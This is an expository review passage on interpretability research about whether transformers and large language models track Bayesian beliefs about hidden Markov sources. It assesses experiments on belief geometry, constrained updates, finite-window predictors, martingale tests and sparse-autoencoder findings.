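An observer starts at the centre, where all four tokens are equally likely. Reading a 0 moves z up to 0.27, and a second 0 moves it to 0.51, so each 0 makes another more likely. If a 2 follows the first 0 instead, x moves to 0.27 and z falls to −0.26, which makes another 0 less likely than at the start. The two numbers x and z are enough to track these changes exactly.

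Riechers and colleagues call this source "quantum" because a single qubit, the smallest unit of quantum memory, could generate it. The disc is a slice through the ball that physicists use to picture a qubit's states. The researchers' "post-quantum" source, the Moon process, has a three-number model that does not correspond to any finite quantum system. The networks are ordinary programs, and they gain no general shortcut to quantum computing because describing N qubits this way can take up to 4ᴺ numbers.

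In the Bloch Walk experiment, a linear map recovered the points in the disc from the transformer's activations with a root mean square error of 0.003, compared with 0.066 for an untrained network. The three types of recurrent network gave similar results. The researchers also tried to recover the beliefs of a 64-state classical model that remembers the last three tokens from the transformer's activations, and the error was again 0.066. This is evidence against only one classical approximation, and an HMM with better-chosen states might approximate the disc more closely.

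The Bloch Walk shares the weakness of Mess3, since the four probabilities in the table reveal x and z. A source called FRDN avoids this weakness because it has only two tokens, a and b, so its next-token forecast is a single number, while three numbers are needed to specify its belief. A linear map recovered these beliefs almost perfectly from the trained networks. However, the test is less demanding than it looks, because every a resets the belief to the same point. The belief therefore depends only on how many b's have come since the last a, or since the start if there has been no a. The networks read eight tokens at a time, which allows at most 16 different beliefs. A network that counted the b's and had a separate cluster of activations for each count could also pass the test.

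These experiments change what "belief" should mean. The Bloch Walk has no finite set of hidden states for a network to hold beliefs about. The network's activations instead follow the state of the smallest linear model that predicts the future. In Mess3, that state happens to be a probability distribution over three hidden states.

### Keeping track of several sources

Representing beliefs about a complicated source can take far more dimensions than a network has. Shai and colleagues noted in 2024 that a perfect predictor would probably need about as many dimensions as there are states in the smallest model of the source. For language, or even a board game, that number would exceed the width of any residual stream.

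A network could represent its belief with fewer numbers if the source consists of parts. For example, a source made of two independent three-state parts has nine joint states, so a belief about the whole source takes eight numbers, since the probabilities add up to one. Separate beliefs about the parts take two numbers each, four in total, and multiplying them gives the joint probabilities. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, call the separate version a factored representation. It loses no information as long as the parts remain independent given the tokens the observer has seen.

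The test ran five sources in parallel, three copies of Mess3 and two of the Bloch Walk. Each step's five outputs became one of 432 arbitrarily numbered tokens, so nothing in a token showed that it had parts. A joint belief about all five sources takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242 numbers, while separate beliefs take 5 × 2 = 10.

The number of dimensions needed to account for 95% of the variation in the transformer's activations fell from about 100 before training to 11 after it. A joint code would have needed 135. A linear map recovered the beliefs about each source, and the five beliefs occupied nearly perpendicular directions. The separation began before the first layer, in the vectors that the network assigns to tokens. The main transformer had a residual stream of 120 numbers, too narrow for the full joint belief, but one with 480 gave similar results, so lack of room doesn't explain the factoring.

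The researchers then replaced each token, with some fixed probability, with a random one. If the part of a token that belongs to the first source is very unlikely given what came before, the token is probably noise, so an ideal observer should also discount what it suggests about the other four sources. Factored beliefs, which treat each source separately, miss this link. Even so, the transformers compressed their activations to about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps. When the noise affected 20% of tokens, they stayed near ten. With more noise, they later expanded into more dimensions and predicted better. Recurrent networks also tended towards factored codes, but less cleanly in the wider models.

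The output layer may account for part of this tendency. When the sources are independent, the logarithm of a token's probability is a sum of five terms, one for each source. The output layer computes such logarithms as linear functions of the final vector, so it can use a factored vector directly. Shai and colleagues point out that, in these experiments, the belief about each source corresponds one to one with the forecast of that source's next output. The results therefore don't show whether a transformer would also factor beliefs that the next-token forecast doesn't determine, like those in RRXOR.

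All these sources are tiny compared with language. The 2024 experiments used three to five hidden states and two or three tokens, whereas language models have vocabularies of more than 50,000 tokens. For ordinary text, nobody can compute the ideal beliefs that a probe should be fitted to. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) describes an intermediate case, a language model trained on natural-looking text steered by a hidden variable with eight states. A linear map recovered a noisier version of the ideal observer's beliefs about that variable.

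## Do small transformers update beliefs, follow discrete states or match recent tokens?

If a linear map recovers the right beliefs from a transformer, the transformer could still have computed them in several ways. It might carry out something like Bayes' rule, switch between a few discrete states, or look up the last few tokens in a learned table. When the data come from a known HMM, researchers can compute what each method would output and compare it with the network. Published experiments support all three accounts, partly because the methods give nearly the same answers on most of the sources tested.

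### Adding up evidence from separate tokens

An exact filter computes each belief from the one before. A single attention layer can't do this, because it reads all earlier positions at once and can only add their contributions. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) worked out what form belief updating takes under that restriction.

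Their formula treats each token as if it were the only one the observer had seen. Let π be the source's long-run distribution over its hidden states. The constrained belief at position d is

r = π + Σₛ [P(state at d | token at s) − π]

where the sum runs over all positions s up to d. Each term is the shift in belief that one token would cause on its own. In the exact filter, by contrast, a token's effect depends on the tokens around it.

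For Mess3, the terms have a simple form. Let p be the probability of moving to each of the other two states, and α the probability of emitting the new state's own token. If the probability of state 1 is q now, it is p + (1 − 3p)q one step later, so its distance from ⅓ shrinks by the factor 1 − 3p. Writing u(z) for the immediate shift that token z causes, the formula becomes

r = π + u(z_d) + (1 − 3p)·u(z_{d−1}) + (1 − 3p)²·u(z_{d−2}) + …

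One of the settings that Piotrowski and colleagues used was p = 0.15 and α = 0.6. Here, an A raises the probability of state 1 from 0.333 to 0.6, a shift of 0.267. One step later the same A contributes 0.147, and two steps later 0.081. Working through both rules by hand gives:

| History | Exact probability of state 1 | Constrained sum for state 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| AA | 0.735 | 0.747 |
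| AAA | 0.788 | 0.827 |
| Endless run of As | 0.818 | 0.926 |
| AB | 0.316 | 0.347 |
| BA | 0.513 | 0.527 |

The sum overshoots when tokens agree, because each further A adds the same full shift as the first. With the values from the 2024 Mess3 experiment (p = 0.05 and α = 0.85), two As in a row give a sum of 1.29, which is too large to be a probability. A later part of the network has to correct it.

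Attention can compute this sum if its weights supply the shrinking factor and the vectors it copies from each position supply the shifts. Piotrowski and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on sources with various values of p and α, then examined their activations on every sequence of up to ten tokens. Attention fell by a factor of about 1 − 3p with each step back, almost regardless of the tokens in the sequence. The copied vectors pointed towards the corners of a triangle, one corner for each token. The formula also requires the copied vector to be shorter at any position that receives unusually strong attention from the next one. The first position received much more attention than the others, and its vector was shorter.

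When p is greater than ⅓, the factor 1 − 3p is negative, so in the formula a token's effect on the belief changes sign with each step back. At p = 0.5, for example, the source always leaves its current state, so an A one step back is evidence against state 1, while an A two steps back is weak evidence for it. A single head can't represent these alternating signs because attention weights can't be negative. Transformers with one head learned a distorted version of the belief geometry and predicted worse. Transformers with two heads learned the correct geometry by giving the heads opposite vectors, so that one head added evidence and the other subtracted it.

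The activations after attention formed a fractal that differed from the belief fractal and closely matched the constrained sums when α was between 0.2 and 0.6. Outside that range, the match gradually got worse. The feedforward network then stretched and compressed the post-attention fractal into the belief geometry.

Piotrowski and colleagues noticed the decaying attention before they derived the full formula, so the need for a second head is better evidence for the formula than the decay is. The formula gave the wrong sign for the token vectors at the first two positions, which they could not explain. They also didn't work out how the feedforward network corrects the sum, or intervene on the activations to check that the network uses them this way. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) points out that the original Mess3 study didn't test its belief directions causally either. It proposes Mess3 as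 a testbed for interventions, because the correct output can be calculated for any belief a researcher inserts.

Another limitation of attention is that its weights add up to one, so it averages evidence when an ideal observer would accumulate it. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) examined 45 transformers that had to infer a hidden cause from the tokens it influenced. The exact belief took five values, but the networks' internal value after attention took only three (positive, negative, and zero when the tokens disagreed), so it reflected the direction of the evidence but not the amount.

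### Filtering a source described in the prompt

A transformer trained on a single source can store that source's probabilities in its weights. In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) prevented this by generating every sequence from a new random HMM with five hidden states and five symbols. Each sequence began with a ten-token header that encoded the HMM's probabilities, followed by the observed symbols. The network therefore had to read the probabilities from the header and apply them to the symbols.

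The researchers measured how far the entropy of the network's prediction was from the entropy of the exact answer. Entropy measures uncertainty, and with five possible outcomes it can't exceed 2.32 bits. They trained the networks on sequences of 20 observations and also tested them on longer ones. The average errors, in bits, were:

| Network | Length 20 | Length 30 | Length 50 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
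| Transformer | 0.000075 | 0.0125 | 0.0288 |
| Transformer trained without attention in its top two layers | 0.00157 | 0.555 | 1.79 |
| Feedforward network that receives the whole sequence at once | 0.409 | not given | 0.402 |

The transformer's error at length 50 is about 380 times its error at length 20, but it is still small. The error rises smoothly with length, with no jump just beyond the longest training length, and results from five random seeds were almost identical. Agarwal and colleagues take these results as strong evidence that the network learned one recursive procedure that works at any position.

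In the table's second row, the network without attention in its top layers was accurate at the training length of 20, but its predictions were useless at length 50. Very different methods could therefore produce a close match at length 20. The full transformer can't be applying one update per layer, since it has nine layers and handled 50 symbols. It could combine updates in parallel, as in an associative scan, or rely on recent symbols. In sources with randomly drawn probabilities like these, the past state usually has little effect after several steps, so a network that used only the last ten or so symbols could also come close to the exact answer.

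Agarwal and colleagues also compared different types of network, and the transformer in that comparison had an error of 0.049 bits, about 650 times that of the main transformer. They describe this second transformer as a smaller model, matched in size to the other networks. But they list it at 2.7 million parameters and the main one at 2.68 million, so size can't explain the difference. The only other reason they give is that the main transformer was "task-optimized", and they don't say what this involved. The listed sizes are also doubtful, since a transformer with the main model's stated nine layers and width of 256 would have about 7 million parameters.

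This affects the paper's conclusions about which architectures filter best. Mamba, the state-space model from the section on automata, had an error of 0.024 bits, lower than the matched transformer's but about 300 times the main transformer's. An LSTM, a recurrent network with learned gates, had an error of 0.41 bits, no better than the feedforward network. Recurrent networks in the previous section learned to represent beliefs about a fixed source, so the LSTM's difficulty may have been with reading a new source's rules from the header.

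Two other details weaken the claim that the transformer computes exact posteriors. First, matching entropies don't guarantee matching probabilities, so Agarwal and colleagues also compare the probabilities directly at length 20. They report a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of 0.00011 nats and a total variation distance of 0.018. KL divergence measures how much worse one does by predicting with the wrong probabilities, and a nat is 1.44 bits of information. A total variation distance of 0.018 means that 1.8% of the probability is in the wrong place on average. These figures can't both be right, because by a standard result called Pinsker's inequality, that distance requires a divergence of at least 0.00065 nats. Second, the paper describes the training target both as the next symbol and as the exact belief about the hidden state. If it was the belief, the experiment shows that a transformer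 can learn to filter when trained to do so, but not that it learns to filter from predicting the next symbol alone.

### A window of about six tokens

Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) mostly studied pretrained language models in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, but they also trained a small transformer on a single HMM with three hidden states and three symbols. One layer with one attention head was enough. In a related test with 12 symbols, networks with up to 24 layers predicted no better than a one-layer network.

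The trained network gave most of its attention to about six recent tokens, which suggested that it predicts from a finite window. To test this, Dai and colleagues calculated the best additive predictor for a window of eight tokens. This predictor scores each possible token at each position in the window and adds up the scores. They fitted a linear probe to recover the window's tokens from the network's activations after attention, and applied the additive predictor's weights to the result. This combined map from activations to predictions was almost identical to the one the network had learned. The difference shrank as the window grew and levelled off at about six tokens.

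The additive predictor has a rival, a table with a separate prediction for every possible window. With three symbols and eight places, the table has 6,561 entries. Dai and colleagues compared the network with both predictors, using a similarity score that equals 1 for a perfect match:

| Part of the network | Match with the additive predictor | Match with the table |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Activations after attention | Rises to 0.95 as the window grows | Levels off at 0.76 |
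| Final predictions | Falls to 0.97 as the window grows | About 1.0 |

Attention thus produces an additive summary, and the feedforward network turns it into the predictions that the table would give. Piotrowski and colleagues found the same split between attention and the feedforward network. Their constrained belief is a weighted sum over past tokens, so it is an additive summary that a window predictor could also use. With p = 0.15, the six most recent tokens account for 97% of the total weight. The two papers may be describing the same computation, one as an approximate belief and the other as a window.

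The match also doesn't show that the network stores the six tokens separately. The probe and the predictor are both linear, so recovering the tokens and then applying the predictor's weights is equivalent to reading the predictor's scores directly from the activations. A network that kept only a running summary with the right scores would pass the same test. The table is also a poor alternative to Bayesian filtering as an explanation, because the best table for a long enough window contains the exact filter's predictions.

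Attention patterns can help distinguish the accounts. In the constrained formula, attention depends only on how often the source changes state. In an exact filter, the noisiness of the symbols also matters, because a clear new symbol makes older ones redundant, while noisy symbols have to be combined. Dai and colleagues found that the attention window widened as the symbols became noisier. Their network seems to have adjusted its window to the noise as well as the rate of change, as a good approximation to the filter would.

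The window also widened when the state transitions became more random, which fits neither account well. Dai and colleagues attribute this to the past's influence fading more slowly in such sources, but by the definitions earlier in their paper it fades faster. We would then expect a narrower window under both the filter and the constrained formula.

### Four clusters for four states

If a transformer followed the source's hidden states like a finite automaton, its activations should move between clusters with the source's transition probabilities. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested this on two-layer transformers trained on HMMs with four hidden states and six symbols. The single-author study had 15 main training runs, with five random seeds for each of three conditions.

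The three conditions had the same transition probabilities but differed in how much the symbols revealed about the hidden state. State 1 emitted its most common symbol with probability 0.78 in the easy condition, 0.45 in the medium one and 0.24 in the hard one. Training stopped once a network's predictions were within 0.02 nats per token of the exact filter's.

A linear probe recovered the exact beliefs from the trained networks with an R² of 0.925, 0.849 and 0.777 in the three conditions. These scores don't show that the networks learned to track beliefs, because the probe did about as well on untrained networks and better on a plain record of the last four tokens. X ran the same test on transformers with random weights and on the four-token record, which involved no network. In the medium condition, the average KL divergence between the probe's beliefs and the exact ones was 0.0246 nats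 for the trained networks, 0.0247 for the untrained ones and 0.0114 for the four-token record. The results in the other conditions were similar, with the four-token record slightly ahead in the easy condition and far ahead in the hard one.

An untrained transformer can do this well because its random weights still mix the latest token with an average of earlier ones, and a fitted linear map can extract an approximate belief from the mixture. The control undermines the 2024 Mess3 result less, because the probe's error fell during training in that experiment. X's networks were also trained on far fewer sequences, at most 36,000 counting repeats, compared with 64 million in the Mess3 experiment.

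To look for discrete states, X sorted the activations into four clusters, matched each cluster to a hidden state, and estimated the transition probabilities between clusters on new sequences. The table gives the average KL divergence between the true transition probabilities and the recovered ones, so lower is better:

| Condition | Trained network | Untrained network | Shuffled states |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
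| Easy | 0.114 | 0.120 | 0.379 |
| Medium | 0.221 | 0.271 | 0.355 |
| Hard | 0.360 | 0.350 | 0.367 |

In the easy condition, clusters from both the trained and untrained networks recovered the transitions well. A single symbol usually identifies the state there, so clustering activations by their latest token can recover much of the transition structure. Training made a clear difference only in the medium condition, where it improved the result in all five seeds. In the hard condition, the clusters were no better than random labels.

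The interventions followed the same pattern. X replaced an activation with one from another sequence, taken from either the same cluster or a different one. In the easy condition, an activation from the same cluster changed the output by 0.009 nats, while one from a different cluster changed it by 0.236. The automaton account predicts this difference, since histories in the same state should be interchangeable. The corresponding changes were 0.007 and 0.080 nats in the medium condition, and 0.001 and 0.003 in the hard condition.

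X also replaced activations with the average activation of a chosen cluster, then measured the mismatch between the output and the symbol probabilities of the matching hidden state. In the easy condition, inserting the correct cluster's average reduced the mismatch from 0.785 to 0.323 nats, while inserting a wrong cluster's average raised it to 0.938. In the hard condition, both reduced it to about 0.022, so it made no difference which state the cluster was supposed to represent.

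The networks in X's hard condition may have learned almost nothing from context. The symbols in that condition carry so little information that even an observer who was told the hidden state would predict the next symbol only about 0.019 nats better than one who knew just the overall symbol frequencies. The stopping rule allowed a shortfall of 0.02 nats, so a network that ignored its input entirely could have met it, and the actual shortfall averaged 0.0190 nats. X interprets the condition as a case where the network's representation is smoother and lacks four distinct regions. A failure to learn from context is a simpler explanation, and if it is right, the lack of clusters is little evidence of how a well-trained transformer handles ambiguous symbols.

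The medium condition therefore provides the best evidence for discrete states, though that evidence is modest. X gave the clustering algorithm the number of states and used the true states to label the clusters. A second set of transition probabilities produced the same decline from the easy condition to the hard one. The clusters are a useful summary when symbols reveal the state, but a Bayesian filter would also produce clusters in that case, because exact beliefs then lie close to the corners of the space of probabilities.

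### Why the accounts agree

The past gives information about the future only through the source's current hidden state, so a source with n hidden states can carry at most ln n nats of information from past to future. Suppose one predictor knows the whole past and another starts reading now. Over the next k tokens, the first predictor's total advantage is at most ln n, which averages to at most (ln n)/k per token. If the source's statistics don't change over time, the advantage also shrinks with each token read, so by the k-th token it is no more than that average. For three hidden states, ln n is 1.10, so a predictor that sees only the last nine tokens loses at most 0.11 nats per token, and one that sees the last 99 loses at most 0.011.

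*Prediction with a Short Memory* (2016) used this limit to show that a window of about (log n)/ε tokens brings the average error in the predicted probabilities below √ε, even if the predictor only counts what followed each window earlier in a very long sequence. In many sources, the influence of old tokens fades much faster than the limit requires. *Transformers as Multi-task Learners* (2025) shows that when symbols are informative about the hidden states, a belief computed from recent symbols alone gradually approaches the full belief.

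Forgetting also explains why a filter that rounds its beliefs, and is therefore a finite automaton, can stay accurate on long sequences. Feng and Meng (2026), in *Recursive memory for prediction and generation*, show that if every hidden state can follow every other, the filter forgets old rounding errors, so they never build up. Such a machine can make any prediction about the future with error at most ε, using memory that grows only with log(1/ε). It can have many more states than the four clusters that X looked for. It needs more memory when it generates a sequence by feeding its outputs back in, because small prediction errors then add up.

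When older tokens add little information about the next token beyond what recent tokens provide, an exact Bayesian filter, a short window of recent tokens and a large enough finite automaton all make nearly the same predictions. If a transformer's predictions match one of them, that is only weak evidence against the others.

The amount of training data can distinguish a table from the other models. The number of entries in a table for windows of d tokens grows exponentially with d, and *Prediction from compression for models with infinite memory* (2024) reports that, for a given amount of data, the error of the best predictor of this kind grows in proportion to that number. A filter has far fewer quantities to learn. Good predictions on windows absent from the network's training data would therefore be evidence against a table, though an additive window predictor could also make them.

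### Sources that would separate them

To tell a filter from a short window, you need a source in which old tokens stay important. Feng and Meng analyse one in which each bit is a noisy copy of the bit n places earlier. Suppose n is 100 and a quarter of the copies are flipped. Any 100 bits in a row are then independent fair coin tosses, so a predictor that sees only the last 99 can only guess, while one that also sees the 100th can be right 75% of the time. This source has 2¹⁰⁰ hidden states, so the limit above allows it a long memory. Accuracy of 75% would rule out a short window, but a transformer could reach it with a single attention head that looks back exactly 100 places, without computing any belief about the source as a whole.

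A stricter test would use a variant of parity in which a source emits fair coin tosses and, about once every hundred tokens, a parity token that marks whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. After one parity token, a filter can predict every later one by storing a single bit. A window predictor can do so only if its window reaches back to the previous parity token. The constrained sum fails almost completely, because a single coin toss carries no information about parity and its term in the sum is therefore zero. To predict the parity tokens, a transformer would have to combine tokens in some way other than adding their separate contributions, for example by counting the ones.

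Parity can't distinguish a filter from a two-state automaton, because the filter's beliefs are certain after the first announcement. Distinguishing them requires a source that changes state rarely and emits very noisy symbols, such as a version of Mess3 with p = 0.01 and α = 0.4. Each token is then weak evidence, so the belief changes gradually over dozens of tokens. An automaton with one state per hidden state couldn't represent these gradual changes, a six-token window would miss most of the evidence, and the constrained sum would overshoot badly. A researcher could then repeat X's swaps between histories that fall in the same cluster but have different exact beliefs. The output should stay the same if the network follows discrete states, but change by the amount Bayes' rule predicts if it tracks beliefs.

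## Do large pretrained language models track beliefs?

The networks in the last two sections learned from sources that researchers had designed. Large language models learn from text that people wrote, so researchers have to test them differently. They either put data from a known source into the prompt and compare the model's predictions with an ideal observer's, or search the model's activations for belief-like shapes as it processes ordinary text.

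### Learning from a prompt as Bayesian inference

In-context learning is a language model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. After "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", GPT-3 completed "Marie Curie was" with "Polish". *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) proposes that a model does this by inferring what kind of document it is reading.

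In their theory, every training document has a hidden concept θ, such as "short biography". The concept sets the transition probabilities of an HMM, which generates the text. To predict such documents well, a model has to infer the concept from the words so far. Its prediction is then an average over concepts, weighted by their probability given the prompt:

P(output | prompt) = Σ_θ P(output | θ, prompt) · P(θ | prompt)

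As examples accumulate, the weight shifts to the concept they share.

Inferring the concept is harder because prompts don't look like training documents. A biography usually goes from a person's nationality to their occupation, but a prompt may jump to another person's name. Xie and colleagues proved that the inference still works if each example favours the right concept by more than these joins between examples can favour a rival. Suppose each example is four times as likely under the right concept as under a rival, and each join can favour the rival by a factor of two at most. Each example then at least doubles the odds, so ten examples take the right concept from even odds to at least 1,024 to 1. If a join could favour the rival by a factor of five, the proof would give no guarantee.

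The theorem describes an ideal predictor that has learned the training distribution perfectly. Xie and colleagues also trained small transformers and LSTMs on artificial documents with this structure, and both learned from examples in the prompt. But larger models learned better from the examples than smaller ones with the same training loss, which the theory doesn't explain.

### The martingale test

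Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, derived a test from this hypothesis. It applies to exchangeable data, whose order carries no information, such as repeated tosses of one coin. Suppose a Bayesian predictor generates some further tosses itself and then updates on them. Its prediction may rise or fall in a single run, but it can't change on average, because the predictor has learned nothing new about the coin. This is the martingale property:

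P(Zₙ₊₁ = z | Z₁, …, Zₙ) = P(Zₙ₊ₖ = z | Z₁, …, Zₙ)

The left side is the prediction for the next outcome, and the right side is the prediction for the outcome k steps ahead, averaged over everything the predictor might generate in between.

For example, suppose an observer starts by considering every bias of a coin equally likely. After three heads in four tosses, the observer gives heads a probability of 2/3. If an imagined fifth toss lands heads, the probability rises to 5/7, and if it lands tails, it falls to 4/7. The average, 2/3 × 5/7 + 1/3 × 4/7, is still 2/3. A predictor that moved to 0.8 and 0.5 would average 0.7, so its own imagined data would have made it more confident. Falck and colleagues call this an introspective hallucination. It would matter if, say, a drug company had results for 50 of the 100 patients in a trial and used a language model to simulate the rest.

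Falck and colleagues tested six models, including Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. With 50 coin tosses in the prompt, most models passed the test over 25 generated tosses, with GPT-4 the main exception. Failures were more common over 100 generated tosses. When the prompt contained numbers from a normal distribution, every model tested except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on short text records of symptoms and diagnoses. They concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

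The failures over long runs are weaker evidence than those over short ones, as the researchers acknowledge. A model with a 1% chance of going off course at each toss would do so in 22% of runs of 25 tosses and 63% of runs of 100. The test also assumes that the observer is sure order doesn't matter. The ideal filter for Mess3 would fail it, because after a long run of As it gives the next token a 0.77 probability of being A, but gives a token far ahead a probability of only about one third. Order matters in most text, so a Bayesian observer trained on text might not rule out that it matters in a list of coin tosses.

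Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that the models deviate from exact Bayesian prediction and ask how much accuracy they lose as a result. With 256 coin tosses in the prompt, Qwen2.5-7B's prediction loss was only 0.020 bits per toss higher than a Bayesian's. But with that many tosses, copying the observed frequencies would do about as well, so short prompts are more informative. After four examples from a four-symbol source, the model's predictions, averaged over different orders of the examples, differed from the Bayesian ones by 0.12 bits and from the raw frequencies by 0.88 bits. Raw frequencies do badly here because they leave almost no probability for symbols that haven't appeared.

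In this task, however, the Bayesian rule amounts to adding ½ to each symbol's count before computing the frequencies. Adding 1 instead, which corresponds to a different prior, fitted the model almost as well, at 0.13 bits, so the result doesn't show whether the model has a belief about the source or just counts with a small correction. The model does use the counts. When Chlon and colleagues copied a small set of directions in the activations from one prompt to another with different counts, the output changed by 85 to 88% of the expected amount, while copying random directions had no such effect.

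The penalty for depending on order isn't always small. On questions with several evidence passages, Qwen2.5-7B did 0.10 nats per token worse with a single passage order than with averaging over orders. Llama-3.1-8B did only 0.01 nats per token worse.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, found drift at the start of a run rather than the end. They had Llama-3.1-8B answer the same multiple-choice question many times in a row, with its earlier answers in its context. Its average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Putting five independently sampled answers in the prompt removed most of the drift. Kim and colleagues point out that a stable average is necessary for the martingale property but doesn't prove it. A model that just copied the frequencies of its earlier answers would also satisfy the property, so even satisfying it fully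 would be modest evidence.

Some early drift is compatible with approximate Bayesian inference. According to *Position* (2025), even transformers trained specifically for Bayesian prediction become slightly too confident over the first few steps, then satisfy the martingale property. *Martingale Score* (2025) applies the same idea to models that reason in text, checking whether a model's initial belief predicts how that belief will change. A Bayesian's initial belief shouldn't predict the change, but a model that entrenches its belief tends to become surer of whatever it first thought.

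### Hidden Markov models in the prompt

Dai and colleagues studied how 12 open models make such predictions. The models had 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and came from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo families. Each prompt contained only a sequence of symbols from an HMM with four hidden states. The researchers tested 75 settings, combining five levels of randomness in the transitions, five in the symbols, and alphabets of two, four or eight symbols. In most settings, as the sequence grew towards 4,096 symbols, the models' predictions approached those of an exact filter that knew the HMM's probabilities.

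They then compared the models with algorithms that also have to learn the source from the sequence itself:

| Algorithm | What it learns from the sequence | How it predicts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear n-gram | Scores for each symbol at each of the last n places | Adds up the scores |
| Non-linear n-gram | Scores for each combination of the last n symbols | Uses the scores for the current combination |
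| Spectral | One matrix per symbol, from the frequencies of single symbols, pairs and triples | Updates a belief-like vector with the matrix for each new symbol |
| Baum–Welch | The HMM's own probabilities, through repeated re-estimation | Runs the exact filter with these estimates |

No algorithm matched the language models in every setting. Dai and colleagues kept n-gram methods and the spectral method as candidates but ruled out Baum–Welch, which estimates the HMM's parameters explicitly, because it predicted well after only a few symbols while the language models improved gradually. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the researchers gave the number of hidden states to Baum–Welch but not to the language models. The spectral method also estimates parameters, namely its matrices. The result is therefore evidence against one estimation procedure that had extra information, and the language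 models might still estimate the source's parameters in some other way.

A linear map recovered the exact beliefs from the activations of Qwen-3-1.7B, including a noisy version of the fractal that small transformers learn. The researchers then used two sources to test whether the model uses these beliefs. In one, the state changed slowly and the symbols were noisy, so a good predictor had to combine many symbols. In the other, the latest symbol was almost enough to identify the state.

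For each source, they took pairs of sequences that implied different hidden states and edited the activation at the last position of one sequence to match the other. They replaced the whole vector, replaced only its eight main directions of variation, or made the smallest change that made the probe decode the other belief. In later layers, all three edits moved the prediction towards the other sequence's. With the slow and noisy source, the probe already decoded the belief well in the first three layers, but replacing even the whole vector there did not change the prediction. A likely reason is that later layers use the earlier symbols again, which the edit left unchanged.

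Similarly, for both sources, a probe could easily read a forecast based only on the latest symbol, but changing that forecast steered the output only when the latest symbol was enough for good prediction. In OLMo-2-1B, which predicted poorly, a probe read the exact beliefs well, but no edit steered the output.

Editing the n-gram scores had the strongest overall effect on the output. Dai and colleagues conclude that language models don't carry out optimal inference but approximate it with a finite window and something like gradient descent, even where a longer memory would give better predictions. Their comparison is somewhat biased towards this conclusion, because they edited the n-gram method's score for each possible next symbol, which is already close to the model's output, whereas later layers would still have to convert a belief into a forecast. Also, in a source with four states and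 four symbols, one can usually calculate the belief from the next-symbol forecast, as in Mess3, so a successful edit doesn't show which of them the model represents.

Gradient descent and Bayesian inference can also be hard to tell apart. D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026), in *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent*, trained small transformers on sequences in which each token depends on one of the last few tokens, chosen at random. The probability of choosing each place varied between sequences, so the network had to infer it. One way to do this is to divide the credit for each token among the earlier places. If the token one place back would produce the current token with probability 0.6, and the token two places back with probability 0.2, they get 0.75 and 0.25 of the credit. Averaging the credits over the sequence and passing them through a softmax, the function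 that also produces attention weights, gives an estimate of each place's influence. This is one step of mirror descent, a form of gradient descent for numbers that must add up to one. D'Angelo and Flammarion proved that it is a first-order approximation of the Bayes-optimal predictor, and their trained transformers closely matched it.

### When the source changes

In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution (a bell curve). After about 100 numbers, the model's forecast was close to the correct curve. That is too few numbers to trace out such a curve, so the model seems to have a prior that favours bell curves.

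In the main experiment, the first 1,000 numbers had a mean of 300 and the later ones a mean of 700, with a standard deviation of 100 throughout. A Bayesian who assumes the source never changes would average old and new numbers together, and after 300 new numbers would expect a mean of about 392 and a standard deviation of 196. The model adapted much faster. The mean of its predictions soon reached 700, while their spread widened and took about 300 tokens to return to normal. When the researchers switched back and forth between the two means, the model adapted faster with each switch.

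The model is therefore not a Bayesian observer that assumes a fixed source. A Bayesian observer that expects the source to change would, like the model, discount old numbers after a surprise and fail the martingale test, because its predictions depend on the order of the data. A finite window would also produce fast adaptation, but a window of fixed length wouldn't explain why the model's adaptation sped up with practice.

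Sarfati and colleagues also mapped the activations, which lay along a smooth curve for means from 300 to 700. They then steered the model from a mean of 300 towards 700. Moving the activation in a straight line made the forecast much too wide around a mean of 500, while moving it along the curve kept the spread near 100. They conclude that straight-line directions often describe a model's beliefs poorly.

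The wide forecast doesn't rule out a linear belief code, in which a midpoint represents an equal mixture of two forecasts. An equal mixture of the bell curves at 300 and 700 has a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 224, so a linear code also predicts a wide forecast. A single bell curve at 500 is a different belief, and there is no reason for it to lie on the straight line between the other two. Two peaks in the forecast at the midpoint would suggest a mixture.

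### Belief geometry in ordinary text

In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched for belief geometry in Gemma-2-9B as it processed web pages, where the ideal beliefs are unknown. Levinson used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, here of 16,384 features. Levinson then grouped features with similar directions and looked for groups whose combined activity filled a triangle or a tetrahedron, as beliefs about three or four hidden states would. Thirteen groups qualified, eleven with triangles and two with tetrahedra.

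A triangle can arise without any belief, for example if three features cover different parts of the same range of contexts. Levinson therefore tested whether a point's position in the shape predicted the next token's probabilities better than the best single feature in the group. Five of the 13 groups passed, either near the corners, in the interior or in both. Levinson also assembled control groups of random features. Three of these passed the same geometric screening, and all three failed the predictive test. The contrast is weak because there were so few controls. If the five passes had been distributed at random among all 16 groups, all three controls would still have failed about 29% of the time.

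Levinson also steered the model towards chosen corners and had another language model judge whether the resulting text matched each corner's description. The eight groups with descriptions clear enough to test scored between 0.12 and 0.42, while the random groups scored between 0.15 and 0.36, so most of the steering results give little evidence that the descriptions fit the corners.

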